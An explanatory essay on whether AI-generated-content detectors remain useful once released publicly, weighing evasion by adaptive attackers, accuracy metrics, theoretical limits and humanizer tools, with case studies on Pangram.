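# Do publicly released AI-content detectors stay useful once people optimise against them?

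## What an AI-content detector is and how it can be released

AI-content detectors are programs that estimate whether AI made a text, an image, a video or a sound recording. Most compute a score, and many convert the score into a verdict by comparing it with a threshold. Teachers run them on essays, conference organisers on peer reviews, and platforms on uploads. They are also available in everyday consumer software. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) note in *Hitting a Moving Target* that Pangram, a commercial text detector, has integrations with Gmail and Substack.

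Suppose a university builds a detector for student essays and puts it on a public web page. A student who used a chatbot to write an essay can paste it in, check the score, and keep rewording sentences until the score is low enough to hand the essay in. This student is an adaptive attacker, meaning someone who changes content in response to what a detector does. Many other students with chatbot essays will never open the page. A student who wrote her own essay can also use the page to check whether she risks a false accusation. Whether the detector is still worth running after a year of such use depends on what it measures, how much of it the university released, and what the university wants to do with the results.

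### What counts as detection

"Detection" covers checks that rest on quite different evidence. A trained detector relies only on statistical traces of AI generation in the content, such as wording to which a language model assigns unusually high probability, so nobody needs to plant a signal in advance. Some trained detectors are classifiers fitted to labelled examples of human and AI text. Others, called zero-shot detectors, score a text with an existing language model and need no labelled examples.

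A watermark detector looks for a hidden statistical signal that the AI provider added to the content while generating it. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, explains in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) that a key determines many small word choices, so anyone with the key can later test whether a passage fits the pattern. A match is evidence that Claude wrote or heavily edited the passage, but the lack of one proves little, since the text may come from another company's model or have been thoroughly rewritten.

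A signed provenance record is cryptographically signed metadata, attached to a file, that states how the file was made. The common standard is C2PA, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Checking a record means verifying its signature, with little analysis of the pixels or words themselves. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, points out that a valid signature does not establish that the recorded history is true or complete. The record is also lost when someone takes a screenshot of the content.

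The US standards agency, NIST, groups watermarks and metadata together as "provenance data tracking" in *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024). It considers them suitable for broad audiences and suggests that detection from traces in the content may suit professional analysts better. Another common division is between active and passive methods. Active methods need the cooperation of whoever runs the generator (Perrone and Romano, 2026, in *ARB*), while passive ones need only the finished text. A university can therefore build a trained detector by itself but cannot add a watermark to another company's chatbot, so the detector on the university's web page is almost certainly a trained one.

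### Degrees of release

There are several options between publishing a detector and keeping it secret. In *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) set out a scale of detector exposure, which they developed after workshops with ten people from newsrooms, technology companies and human rights work. They were considering fake video, but most of the scale also applies to text.

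Releasing a detector's weights exposes it the most. Anyone can download the detector and run it privately without limit, and the publisher never learns who is doing so or why and cannot recall the copies. An attacker with the weights can train a generator directly against the detector, and can calculate how each change to the input affects the score, which other attackers have to find out by trial and error. Leibowicz and colleagues conclude that every determined adversary with a copy can hide the artefacts the detector looks for.

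With unlimited queries and visible scores, the attacker no longer has the detector itself but gets a score for every submission. If an edit lowers a draft's score from 0.97 to 0.91, the draft is still flagged, but the attacker knows the edit helped and can build on it. Leibowicz and colleagues estimate that beating a detector that is 99.9 per cent accurate would take about 1,000 variations of the same item, on average. This figure is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that each variation has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of evading detection. Near-copies tend to get similar scores, so an attacker who varies the item without using the scores could need many more attempts, and one who follows the scores could need far fewer.

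A detector that limits queries and returns only a verdict reveals much less. Each submission yields a single bit, so an attacker whose draft is far from the threshold sees the same "AI" verdict after every edit, whether or not the edit helped. The query limit slows the search further, unless the attacker opens more accounts. Still, the student in the example needs only one essay to pass, and a draft that starts near the threshold may pass within a few tries.

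A published paper can also expose a detector to attack. If researchers describe the design but withhold the trained weights, an attacker with enough data and computing power can train a copy, called a surrogate detector, and practise evading it. The surrogate's weaknesses will differ somewhat from the original's.

Restricted access means that only approved users can submit content. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a current example, a watermark detector open to eligible organisations such as regulators and fact-checkers, alongside a free public checker for signed records. Outsiders can learn from a restricted detector only through an approved user, by leak or theft. Leibowicz and colleagues imagine a state agency using a reporter's stolen password until the operator notices the spike in traffic and locks the account. An operator cannot cut off access this way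 once a detector's weights are public.

Even if outsiders do not know that a detector exists, its owner gives information away by acting on the results. In Leibowicz and colleagues' ranking, immediately removing or labelling an item gives the strongest signal. A delayed response to an account, with no mention of which item caused it, gives a weak signal, and aggregate statistics give none. If a platform takes down flagged uploads within seconds, anyone with an account can in effect query its secret detector. A university that opens disciplinary cases based on a secret detector also reveals a verdict on each essay, but slowly, and few students would risk a disciplinary case to learn it.

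### Measuring accuracy

The false positive rate is the share of human-made items that a detector wrongly flags as AI-made. The true positive rate is the share of AI-made items that it correctly flags. Lowering the score needed to flag an item tends to raise both rates, so a true positive rate is meaningful only when the false positive rate is also given. Researchers often set the false positive rate at 1 per cent. A third measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on a single threshold. It is the probability that the detector gives a random AI-made item a higher score than a random human-made one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

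Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, ran nine text detectors on 720 AI and 1,440 human documents from RAID, a public benchmark. They set each detector's threshold so that it would flag about 1 per cent of the human documents as AI. On unaltered text, five of the detectors performed as follows.

| Detector | AUROC | True positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.874 | 24% |
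| Binoculars | 0.854 | 74% |
| Lastde | 0.840 | 41% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 0.828 | 69% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 XL) | 0.763 | 58% |

RADAR, a classifier whose developers trained it against a paraphrasing program, has the best AUROC of the five detectors but the worst catch rate. Binoculars, which compares how two related language models rate the same text, has three times RADAR's catch rate. The version of Fast-DetectGPT with the lowest AUROC, which relies on an old, small language model, still has more than twice RADAR's catch rate.

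AUROC is the area under the curve that plots a detector's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every possible threshold. False positive rates below 1 per cent take up only one hundredth of the plot's width, so a detector could miss every AI text in that region, catch all of them beyond it, and still score 0.99. Tufts, Zhao and Li (2024), in *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, found that AUROC tracked the true positive rate best at false positive rates between 40 and 60 per cent, where a school would be flagging about half of its honest students. On one task, a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 caught under 20 per cent of AI text at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

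The same masking occurs when the text changes and the detector stays the same. Perrone and Romano gave Fast-DetectGPT news, stories and web text that language models had written from scratch, and it caught 91 per cent at 1 per cent false positives, with an AUROC of 0.990. They then gave it human texts that the same models had reworded. AUROC slipped to 0.874, still a respectable-looking number, and the catch rate fell to 31 per cent. (Whether a detector ought to flag a person's own essay after an AI has polished it is a separate question, and schools answer it differently.)

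A detector's false positive rate also depends on the texts used to measure it. In *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025), a study of peer reviews at machine-learning conferences, a Binoculars threshold meant to give 1 per cent false positives flagged 2.2 per cent of human-written reviews for the ICLR conference, and one meant to give 0.1 per cent flagged 0.8 per cent. Text length can have a larger effect. With its threshold unchanged, RADAR flagged 61 per cent of human-written texts that Shill and Nandi had cut to 50 words.

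### New generators and deliberate evasion

Detectors lose accuracy on text from generators unlike those their developers had in mind, and the loss can be close to total. At the setting that flagged 2.2 per cent of human reviews, Binoculars caught 99.6 per cent of the reviews from a Llama model but 54.2 per cent of those from a GPT model, although nobody had tried to disguise the text. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) reports that Fast-DetectGPT, at 1 per cent false positives, caught about 81 per cent of news text from Llama 2 13B and 2 per cent from GPT-5-Chat.

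Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, worked from within ETS, which runs the GRE admissions test. He had seven GPT models write essays on two GRE prompts and trained a separate detector on each model's output. Detectors for GPT-4 and its close relatives worked well on one another's essays, with AUROC above 0.8, but poorly on essays from GPT-5 and o4-mini. One detector trained on essays from all seven models worked very well on each of them. Hao reports only AUROC, so catch rates at a strict threshold could be less impressive. Still, his result suggests that detection depends mainly on which models the training data covers. *LLMTrace* (2025) offers similar evidence, since one of its detectors did better on recent generators than on old ones, most plausibly because its training data covered the recent ones better.

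Deliberate evasion is a separate problem from the release of new models, and Ren and colleagues measured how Pangram handled both. It caught 96 per cent of scientific abstracts that a language model had rewritten with ordinary instructions, but only 27 per cent when the instructions had been optimised to evade Pangram. After GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, Pangram flagged only 34 per cent of that model's abstracts as wholly or partly AI, even without such optimisation. Pangram's own test at the time showed a detection rate of 99.5 per cent for GPT-5.4. Ren and colleagues cannot fully explain the gap, but suggest that text length or their choice of prompt may be responsible. An updated version of Pangram in May did much better on their abstracts.

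When a new generator appears, a detector's developer can run it, collect as many labelled samples as needed and retrain, which closes the gap until the next model comes out. Retraining against evaders, by contrast, gives them a new version to test against. Secrecy can only help with evasion, because a new generator's text differs from the detector's training data whether or not the detector is public.

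A drop in accuracy during the year after a detector's release is therefore weak evidence of how much the release itself hurt the detector. Measuring that effect would require comparing the detector's accuracy on evaders' text with its accuracy on text from the same generators by people who ignored it. A change in generators could account for much of the drop. For eight of the nine detectors that Shill and Nandi tested, the choice of generator changed performance more than any attack did, although the attacks were fixed edits that were not tuned against a particular detector.

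Human writing also changes over time, and detectors can then wrongly flag people who wrote their own text. Ren and colleagues trained a detector with human abstracts from 2010 and tested it on later ones, all written before chatbots. It correctly classified 85.9 per cent of human sentences from 2010, but only 73.4 per cent of those from 2020. Retraining is harder in this case because verified human writing from after 2022 is scarce and expensive.

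### What "useful" can mean

People who disagree about releasing detectors often have different uses in mind. The most demanding use is proving that a particular person used AI. Schnell, a mathematical scientist at the University of Michigan, imagines an instructor who pastes an essay into a detector and reads "98% AI-generated". He then considers a simpler detector that flags 95 per cent of AI essays and 5 per cent of human ones. If 1 per cent of 10,000 essays are AI-made, it flags 95 of the 100 AI essays and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so a flagged essay has about a 16 per cent chance of being AI-made. If half the essays are AI-made, that chance rises to 95 per cent.

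Even with a stricter threshold, most flags would be wrong in the 1 per cent case. The Binoculars figures from the table give 74 correct flags and 99 false ones, so only 43 per cent of flags would be correct. Evasion makes each flag less reliable, because it removes guilty students from the flagged group but leaves the innocent ones in it. If every cheating student evaded well enough to bring the catch rate down to 27 per cent, about 21 per cent of flags would be correct. Certainty about a single essay would require showing that no human could have written it, which Schnell calls "an audacious claim" for ordinary prose. Even correctly identifying an essay as AI-written does not establish that the student broke a rule.

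Large-scale screening is a less demanding use of a detector. A journal or a platform sorts thousands of items and has a person look at the flagged ones, so a false positive takes up some staff time and may lead to an awkward email. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose that an organisation first set a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate it will accept, such as 0.5 per cent, and then compare detectors by how much AI-written text they catch under that cap. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) recommends building detectors for specific uses, since searching for any trace of AI requires a different measure of success than searching for mostly AI-written text. Adaptive attackers weaken a screening system in proportion to their numbers, because a detector that any determined person can evade still catches people who don't try to evade it.

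The third job is measuring the share of AI text in a large collection, with no accusation against anyone. Here even a mediocre detector will do, provided its error rates are known. If it flags a fraction *f* of the collection, the AI share is

(*f* − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

If a detector has a true positive rate of 74 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, and it flags 8.3 per cent of a collection, then 10 per cent of the collection is AI-made. This estimate depends on the error rates being accurate. If evasion had cut the true positive rate to 27 per cent without anyone noticing, the detector would flag only 3.6 per cent of the same collection, and a calculation that still used 74 per cent would put the AI share below 4 per cent. Changes in human writing over time can make the estimate too high. When Ren and colleagues trained a widely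 used method for estimating AI share on text from 2010, it attributed 15.1 per cent of the sentences in 2020 abstracts to AI, although the true share was then close to zero.

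## The argument that a public detector defeats itself

The case against wide release grew out of two reasonable but conflicting demands. In 2020 Facebook funded the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest to build detectors for manipulated video. Nine experts advised on how to run it. They wanted journalists, fact-checkers and civil society groups to have better access to detectors, and they wanted the field to plan for how the makers of fake videos would adapt. A detector becomes easier to evade as more people gain access to it, a problem Leibowicz and colleagues call the "detection dilemma".

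They consulted ten people about this in three one-hour workshops and a three-week review. Three did research and development at global media organisations, three worked on products or policy at large technology companies, two were machine-learning researchers, and two specialised in human rights and misinformation. The group did not attack any real detectors, so its conclusions are informed judgement. The media and technology companies that employed six of the ten could also expect to keep their own access under most restrictions.

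The paper sorts adversaries by skill at evading detection. A few can invent new evasion methods. Determined adversaries can probe a detector and assemble tools from other people's research, while the least skilled depend on ready-made apps. The paper uses six fictional characters to show how these groups interact. "Nation-state Nancy" has a secret military team with its own researchers, and "Market-manipulator Mike", who has similar skills, may need to fool trading algorithms for only a fraction of a second. "Propagandist Paul" and "Bully Bob" use consumer apps. The other two mean no harm. "Researcher Roberta" publishes ways around detectors because she thinks exposing weaknesses improves systems, and "Open Ophelia", a student, builds Roberta's code into a free video editor to make funnier clips. Paul and Bob can then use Roberta's methods without understanding them.

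Secrecy does little against Nancy, who can steal a detector or build a copy. It does more against Paul and Bob, because Roberta and Ophelia cannot turn a detector into an evasion tool if they cannot get it. The right amount of sharing therefore depends partly on which adversaries are most common, and Leibowicz and colleagues conclude that no single approach is best. They also warn that with too much secrecy, fewer people would work on detection, most defenders would miss the latest advances, and newsrooms in poorer countries might get nothing. They recommend "goldilocks exposure", with the strongest detectors reserved for a small trusted group.

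Keeping a weak detector secret also does not make it accurate. The entry that came first on Facebook's own test videos was about 83 per cent accurate there but only 57 per cent accurate on videos from real users, which nobody had designed to evade detection. The best entry on the users' videos was about 65 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

### From access to evasion

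The argument is that access to a detector gives an attacker feedback, that the attacker can use this feedback to search for a version that passes, that a long enough search will find one, and that the attacker will then share the method with people who could not have found it themselves. If any step fails, release does less harm than the argument predicts.

Some attacks work without the feedback that a public detector gives. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues had a language model reword AI text several times without consulting a detector. On text from Llama 2 13B, five rounds cut the true positive rate of a simple detector based on word probabilities from 99 to 48 per cent, at 1 per cent false positives. The rate for a classifier from OpenAI fell only from 65 to 52 per cent. Both rates would have fallen just as far if the detectors had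 been secret, so releasing them did not cause the drop.

Feedback from the detector made the attack much stronger. In tests on a watermark detector, two rounds of rewording without seeing the scores brought the true positive rate below 50 per cent. When the attacker could see the scores and keep the lowest-scoring version, the rate fell below 10 per cent, although some of the extra drop may come from having more rounds to choose from. Email spammers have long tested messages against filters in a similar way. Nicks and colleagues automated the search by training a language model on detectors' scores.

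Limiting the number of queries can stop the search, but only if the detector is already very good. The estimate that 1,000 variations would beat a detector that is 99.9 per cent accurate assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of passing. On that assumption, an attacker with ten attempts would beat that detector about 1 per cent of the time, but would beat one that catches 74 per cent of AI text, as Binoculars did in Shill and Nandi's test, about 95 per cent of the time. Edits to one draft are not independent, so random edits would succeed less often. Even so, Sadasivan and colleagues found that an attacker with five queries could fool most of the zero-shot detectors and classifiers they tested, although OpenAI's classifiers were harder to fool on some kinds of text.

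Evasion is only worthwhile if the text is still good enough to use. Sadasivan and colleagues had online workers rate reworded passages from 1 to 5. With one rewording program, 89 per cent of passages got a 4 or 5 for grammar or text quality, but only 70 per cent did for preserving the original content. With another program, the share that preserved the content well fell from 92 per cent after one round to 80 per cent after five. These ratings cover the reworded passages in general, and the ones that pass a detector could be worse than average. A spammer can tolerate such losses, while a student whose essay no longer makes the same argument can repair a few sentences by hand and run it through the detector again. Loss of quality therefore makes evasion harder but does not usually prevent it.

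Sharing an evasion method would turn one skilled attacker's success into a problem for every university that uses the detector. But Leibowicz and colleagues' own scenario gives some reason to doubt that many people would use a shared method. Paul and Bob could easily use the free evasion software, but often don't bother because they already work with a different program. Bob doesn't mind if a platform removes his clip after a few hours. A widely shared method also reaches the detector's developers, who can collect examples of its output and retrain the detector. The argument is therefore most convincing when the detector rarely changes and the people it targets badly need to pass, but many of the people a university or platform wants to catch are less motivated.

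### False confidence in content that passes

A detector that people have learned to evade can be worse than no detector, because its users may treat a clean result as evidence that content is authentic. Human rights groups, for example, hope such evidence will make it harder to dismiss genuine footage of abuses as fake, but a forged video that evades the detector gets the same clean result.

Suppose a newsroom thinks a clip is equally likely to be real or AI-made, and checks it with a detector that catches 99 per cent of AI videos and wrongly flags 1 per cent of real ones. If forgers ignore the detector, a clean result lowers the chance that the clip is AI-made to 1 per cent. If forgers always adjust their clips until they pass, the chance stays at about 50 per cent, but a newsroom that trusts the published error rates would still be 99 per cent sure the clip is real. With a detector known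 to catch only 74 per cent of AI videos, it would be 79 per cent sure, so the detector with the better reputation would mislead it more.

Forgers can sometimes evade a secret detector too, but only a public one lets them confirm in advance that they have succeeded. Any viewer who then checks the clip with it will get the same false reassurance. An honest student who shows her teacher a clean result from the university's page has proved little, because a cheating student could have reworded an essay until it got one. More careful wording of results would help, such as "no traces of AI found" instead of "human-made". Leibowicz and colleagues hold that detectors cannot confirm that media is genuine and should be only one part of verification.

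### A limit on every detector

Leibowicz and colleagues expect the contest over fake video to end when the fakes become indistinguishable from real video. Sadasivan and colleagues make a similar argument about text, but state it mathematically, using a quantity called total variation distance (TV).

Any detector with a fixed threshold divides all possible texts into those it flags and those it passes. Total variation distance (TV) is the largest gap between the true and false positive rates that any such division could produce. It is 0 if human writers and the AI are equally likely to produce each text, and 1 if no text could come from both.

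A detector's true positive rate can therefore never exceed its false positive rate by more than TV. On the plot of one rate against the other, the detector's curve cannot rise above a line that runs parallel to the diagonal and TV higher. The space above this line is a right-angled triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV. Since AUROC is the area under the curve, subtracting the triangle from the whole square gives the limit:

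AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If TV is 0.2, AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. If TV is 0.1, the limit is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, no detector could catch more than 21 per cent of AI texts when TV is 0.2, or 11 per cent when it is 0.1.

The formula is sound, but the conclusion that detection will get steadily harder also depends on TV falling as language models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues' evidence for this is limited. They calculated TV exactly for small models trained on artificial three-word sequences, and estimated it for four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. To make the GPT-2 estimate feasible, they sorted the model's vocabulary into five groups and compared only the order in which the groups appeared. In both experiments TV fell as the models grew, but the five groups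 preserve very little of the information a detector normally uses.

*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) goes further, describing convergence with human text as the goal of training and calling detection "a transient phenomenon". That goal fits the initial stage of training, in which a model learns to predict human writing. Developers then train chatbots to give answers that people find helpful, which may move their prose away from typical human writing, so better chatbots won't necessarily write more like people.

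Detectors' results offer a partial check, because a detector that works well sets a minimum for TV. In Perrone and Romano's test, Fast-DetectGPT caught 91 per cent of texts written entirely by AI, with a 1 per cent false positive rate, so TV for those texts must have been about 0.9 or more, allowing for sampling error. Poor results do not set a maximum, since a classifier may fail because it is not the best one possible, as Garland (2026) points out in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*. Fast-DetectGPT's 2 per cent catch rate on news text from GPT-5-Chat therefore does not establish that GPT-5-Chat writes like a human.

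The limit also applies equally to secret and public detectors, so it is not in itself an argument for secrecy. If TV were close to 0, a secret detector would fail too. Secrecy can matter only when TV is large enough for detection to work. An attacker with access to the detector can then look for texts it misses, without having to imitate human writing in general.

### More text from the same source

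Detection can still work when TV is small if the detector can examine more than one text. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, give the example of a Twitter account that may be a bot. Each post is only weak evidence, but the evidence adds up over many posts, just as many tosses reveal a slightly biased coin. The number of independent samples needed grows in proportion to 1/TV². It is on the order of 100 for a TV of 0.1 and 10,000 for a TV of 0.01, multiplied by a factor that depends on the AUROC required. Detection is possible in principle unless TV is exactly 0.

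In their experiments, detection improved with more text, as expected. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it was given two passages from the same source instead of one. Existing detectors improved from around 0.5 to 0.9 as passages got longer. Rewording the AI text reduced performance by about 15 per cent, but longer passages still helped. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026), which tests a newer trained detector, also found that performance improved with length before levelling off somewhere below 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 words).

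The basic result assumes that the samples are independent and come from a single source, and that human and AI writing each follow one fixed distribution. A bot's posts might nearly meet these conditions, but the sentences of an essay share a topic and a style, so later sentences partly repeat the evidence in earlier ones. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent samples, with stronger dependence requiring more samples. However, a teacher usually has one essay of fixed length, and Garland notes that the result gives no useful guarantee for a single document when TV is small. Schnell sees no contradiction between the two papers, because one concerns what happens as human and AI writing become more alike and the other how much evidence is needed to detect the difference that remains.

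Extra text helps a detector less when authorship is mixed. According to a theorem in *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025), the benefit of length is proportional to the square of the share of AI text that is not human-like. If half of the text is human-like, a detector needs about four times as much text for the same guarantee.

People also write differently from one another. Garland supposes, for illustration, that 10 per cent of students write so much like an AI that the TV between their essays and AI essays is only 0.05. A detector that catches 80 per cent of AI essays must then flag at least 75 per cent of these students' honest essays, and so at least 7.5 per cent of all honest essays. Nobody has measured how many students write this way. Perrone and Romano's result suggests that such writers were rare in their material. With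 91 per cent of AI texts caught and 1 per cent of human texts flagged, at most about 1.2 per cent of the human texts could have come from writers that close to AI. But their material was news, stories and web text, and student essays on a set question may be more alike.

Chakraborty and colleagues' reply also assumes that TV stays fixed while the evidence accumulates, but an adaptive attacker can try to reduce it. In *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text*, Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026) prove that someone with samples of human writing can, under certain conditions, bring AI text as close to human text as they like by rewording it repeatedly. One version of the proof assumes that a single number describes human writing: how strongly people favour wording that a language model rates as likely. Another drops this assumption, but needs a number of human samples that grows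 with the number of acceptable versions of the text. A 20-sentence essay with three acceptable wordings for each sentence has about 3.5 billion versions. Longer texts and strict quality requirements can also slow the rewording, and rejecting half of all proposed changes doubles the number of steps.

Most real attackers cannot meet these conditions for the guarantee, but they only need to get close enough to pass. Restricting access to detectors would not stop this method, because it uses samples of human writing and does not require a detector.

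## The argument that a public detector is still worth releasing

Supporters of releasing detectors argue that a public detector can still catch people who make little effort to evade it. Few people who pass off AI text as their own will repeatedly reword it to match samples of human writing, and many just paste in a chatbot's answer, change a few words, and submit it. Supporters add that evasion takes money and effort and makes the text worse, that outsiders can find a detector's errors only if they can test it, and that restricting access favours well-connected institutions.

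### Why the share of optimisers matters

In an invented example, 1,000 of 10,000 documents are AI-made, and people have optimised 200 of those against a detector. The detector catches 95 per cent of ordinary AI text but only 2 per cent of optimised text, and it wrongly flags 1 per cent of human text. It therefore flags 764 AI documents (760 ordinary and 4 optimised) and 90 human ones. If people optimise all 1,000, it flags only 20 AI documents and the same 90 human ones.

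| Share of AI documents that people optimise | AI documents flagged | Human documents flagged | Flags that are correct | AI share of unflagged documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 950 | 90 | 91% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 764 | 90 | 89% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 485 | 90 | 84% | 5.5% |
| 90% | 113 | 90 | 56% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 20 | 90 | 18% | 9.9% |

The detector catches 93 fewer AI documents for every 100 more that people optimise, but most of its flags stay correct until the share of AI documents that are optimised passes about 92 per cent. A clean result loses its value as evidence of human authorship at a much lower share. When 10 per cent of the documents checked are AI-made and people optimise half of those, AI still makes up 5.5 per cent of the documents that pass. That would be acceptable to a journal looking for undisclosed AI text, but not to a newsroom that wants to know whether a document is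 genuine.

The number of wrongly flagged human documents stays at 90 only if the operator does not lower the threshold to win back lost catches.

Some people would optimise against the detector even if it were secret, because general rewording methods don't need access to it. If 5 per cent would do so anyway and release raises the share to 20 per cent, the detector catches about 140 fewer documents, down from 904. That loss could be worth accepting if release also lets many other institutions screen their own documents. The assumed 2 per cent catch rate for optimised documents may be too low, since Pangram still caught 27 per cent of the abstracts that Ren and colleagues had optimised against it.

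### How many people try to evade

No survey appears to have asked students directly whether they use tools sold to evade detection. The closest figures come from *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), a poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates in December 2025. Twelve per cent said they had at some point put AI-generated text directly into assessed work, up from 3 per cent in the 2024 survey. A quarter said they had edited AI-generated text before using it, and 17 per cent said they had edited it with a digital tool.

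These answers give a rough upper limit on the share of AI-using students who try to evade detection. If everyone in both editing groups was trying to evade it, and no student belonged to more than one group, evaders would make up 42 of every 54 students who used AI text, or 78 per cent. The detector in the example would then catch only 22 per cent of AI documents, though 71 per cent of its flags would still be correct. The true share of evaders is probably well below 78 per cent, because students also edit to correct mistakes or to sound more like themselves, and the digital tool may just be a grammar checker.

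Many students have a motive to hide their AI use. In a YouGov survey reported in Times Higher Education's *Quarter of students 'believe AI-assisted work will go undetected'*, 41 to 58 per cent of students who had used AI to create graded work, depending on how they had used it, called that use unacceptable. Fear of being accused of cheating was among the most common deterrents to using AI in Stephenson and Armstrong's poll, but fewer students mentioned it than a year earlier.

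Many students who use AI appear to leave detectable traces in the work they submit. According to Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026), the detection company Turnitin found at least some evidence of AI writing in half of the student work it assessed. That count includes any false positives, as well as work for which teachers had allowed AI. It excludes AI writing that Turnitin missed, so it can't be used to work out what share of AI users evade detection.

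In *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, the biologist Richard She ran Pangram on full-length papers from 13 major journals. Pangram classified at least one passage as AI-written in 12.4 per cent of the papers from 2025, even though their authors could have checked the text with Pangram before submitting it. It flagged almost no passages in papers from 2021 to 2024, so false positives are unlikely to explain much of the 2025 figure. But chatbots were already popular in 2023 and 2024, so Pangram may be missing lighter uses of AI.

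The share of people who optimise against detectors may be rising. The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026) describes large and small technology companies using social media to promote tools for tricking teachers and detectors. Many of these tools are "humanizers", which rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) reported that two of the four most popular writing add-ons in OpenAI's store for customised versions of ChatGPT were humanizers. Its three authors work for Pangram, which benefits if customers see evasion as a serious problem that its product can solve. But if humanizers are that popular, the claim that evasion takes effort looks weaker, since users only have to paste in their text.

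Surveys of students are also a poor guide to social media. A student usually hands in one essay per assignment, but one person running a thousand accounts can optimise every post, so a few evaders could produce most of the AI text on a platform.

### What evasion costs

Masrour and colleagues sorted 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools into three tiers. The best preserved the tone and complexity of the original, the middle group made the writing worse but kept its message, and the worst added invented citations, strings of question marks and nonsensical sentences. GPT-4o compared original passages with their rewrites and judged the rewrite more fluent 26 per cent of the time for the best tier, 15 per cent for the middle tier and 3 per cent for the worst. GPT-4o may be biased towards AI prose, which would count against the rewrites, but the large gaps between tiers are harder to explain by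 that bias. In *I tested popular AI humanizers*, a Tom's Guide journalist wrote that they "made my writing much worse".

Readers may mind a wrong number more than clumsy prose. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) tested whether 11 commercial humanizers preserved facts when they rewrote AI-written essays, emails, news articles and other texts. A program checked the 20 originals that contained numbers, dates, names or phrases in quotation marks. Depending on the tool, 35 to 65 per cent of these texts had at least one such item changed or missing after rewriting. Many of the changes were harmless, such as a reworded sample sentence in an advice article. Counting only numbers and names, the range was 11 to 58 per cent, and 10 of the 11 tools altered at least a fifth of the texts. With so few texts, the figures for individual tools are imprecise.

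Paying for a humanizer doesn't guarantee evasion either. Wang and colleagues scored each tool by the average probability of human authorship that seven commercial detectors gave its output. The best tool scored 0.96 but altered 65 per cent of the texts. Two others scored below 0.2 and still altered 55 and 45 per cent, so their customers got damaged text that most detectors would probably flag anyway. Across the 11 tools, those that evaded detection better tended to preserve less, but the relationship was too weak to rule out chance.

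An open-weight humanizer casts more doubt on the argument from quality. In passages based on US federal agency documents, it kept at least 97 per cent of numbers and names, though it reworded most quotations. Wang and colleagues set four detectors to flag 5 per cent of human text. Averaged across the four, about three-quarters of the humanizer's rewrites escaped detection. The commercial tools rewrote different texts, so the comparison with them is loose. Still, anyone with a suitable computer can run this model without a subscription, and a student can restore a few altered quotations by hand.

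Access to detectors also makes good evasion tools easier to find. Public leaderboards now test humanizers every month and publish their output with scores from several commercial detectors, so a customer can see which tools currently work without submitting any text. Supporters of release therefore can't assume that the difficulty of evasion is fixed, because release helps to reduce it.

### Errors that outsiders can find

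A company that tests its own detector chooses the texts, the prompts and which results to publish. Outside researchers may get quite different results. Ren and colleagues found that Pangram caught far fewer of their GPT-5.4 abstracts than the company's own test had suggested. They could find this out only because Pangram let them submit text.

Disputes over Pangram in 2026 gave many more people a reason to test it. Pangram's *AI Detector* page lets anyone check a text for free. Ruberry (2026) notes in *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* that people have credited the tool with helping to end a lucrative book deal and with exposing AI use at *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*.

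A Nigerian novelist's agents withdrew his first novel after an offer of more than $2 million, saying they could no longer authenticate how he had developed it. He denies using AI. In August 2026 the magazine Pan African Review responded to the case with *AI Learned from Human Writers. Now Human Writers Are on Trial*, which argues that detectors may penalise the careful, formal English that schools teach in former British colonies.

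If formal African English triggers false positives, Pan African Review's older articles should trigger them too. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) recounts a check of this by a blogger known as Cremieux. Pangram flagged none of 150 articles the magazine published before 2024. The share it flagged rose in 2024, then rose sharply in 2025 and 2026. Zero flags in 150 articles is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 2 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The audit makes a large bias against this magazine's writers unlikely, but it is far too small to confirm the company's claim of one mistake in 24,000 cases, quoted in The Week's *Pangram* (2026).

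The old articles might have passed because Pangram had trained on them as examples of human writing. Cremieux asked Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, who said the company had not trained on the magazine's articles. Whitcomb believes him, but outsiders can't check his answer by submitting text to a web page.

Emily Bender's *Pangram is not an oracle* (2026) raises a similar worry about one of Pangram's own tests, which found no false positives in 25,996 student essays. She argues that perfect results usually point to a fault in the evaluation, such as test material leaking into the training data. She also criticises the company for case studies that report only false positives or only missed AI text. A program could score perfectly on either measure alone by giving every text the same label.

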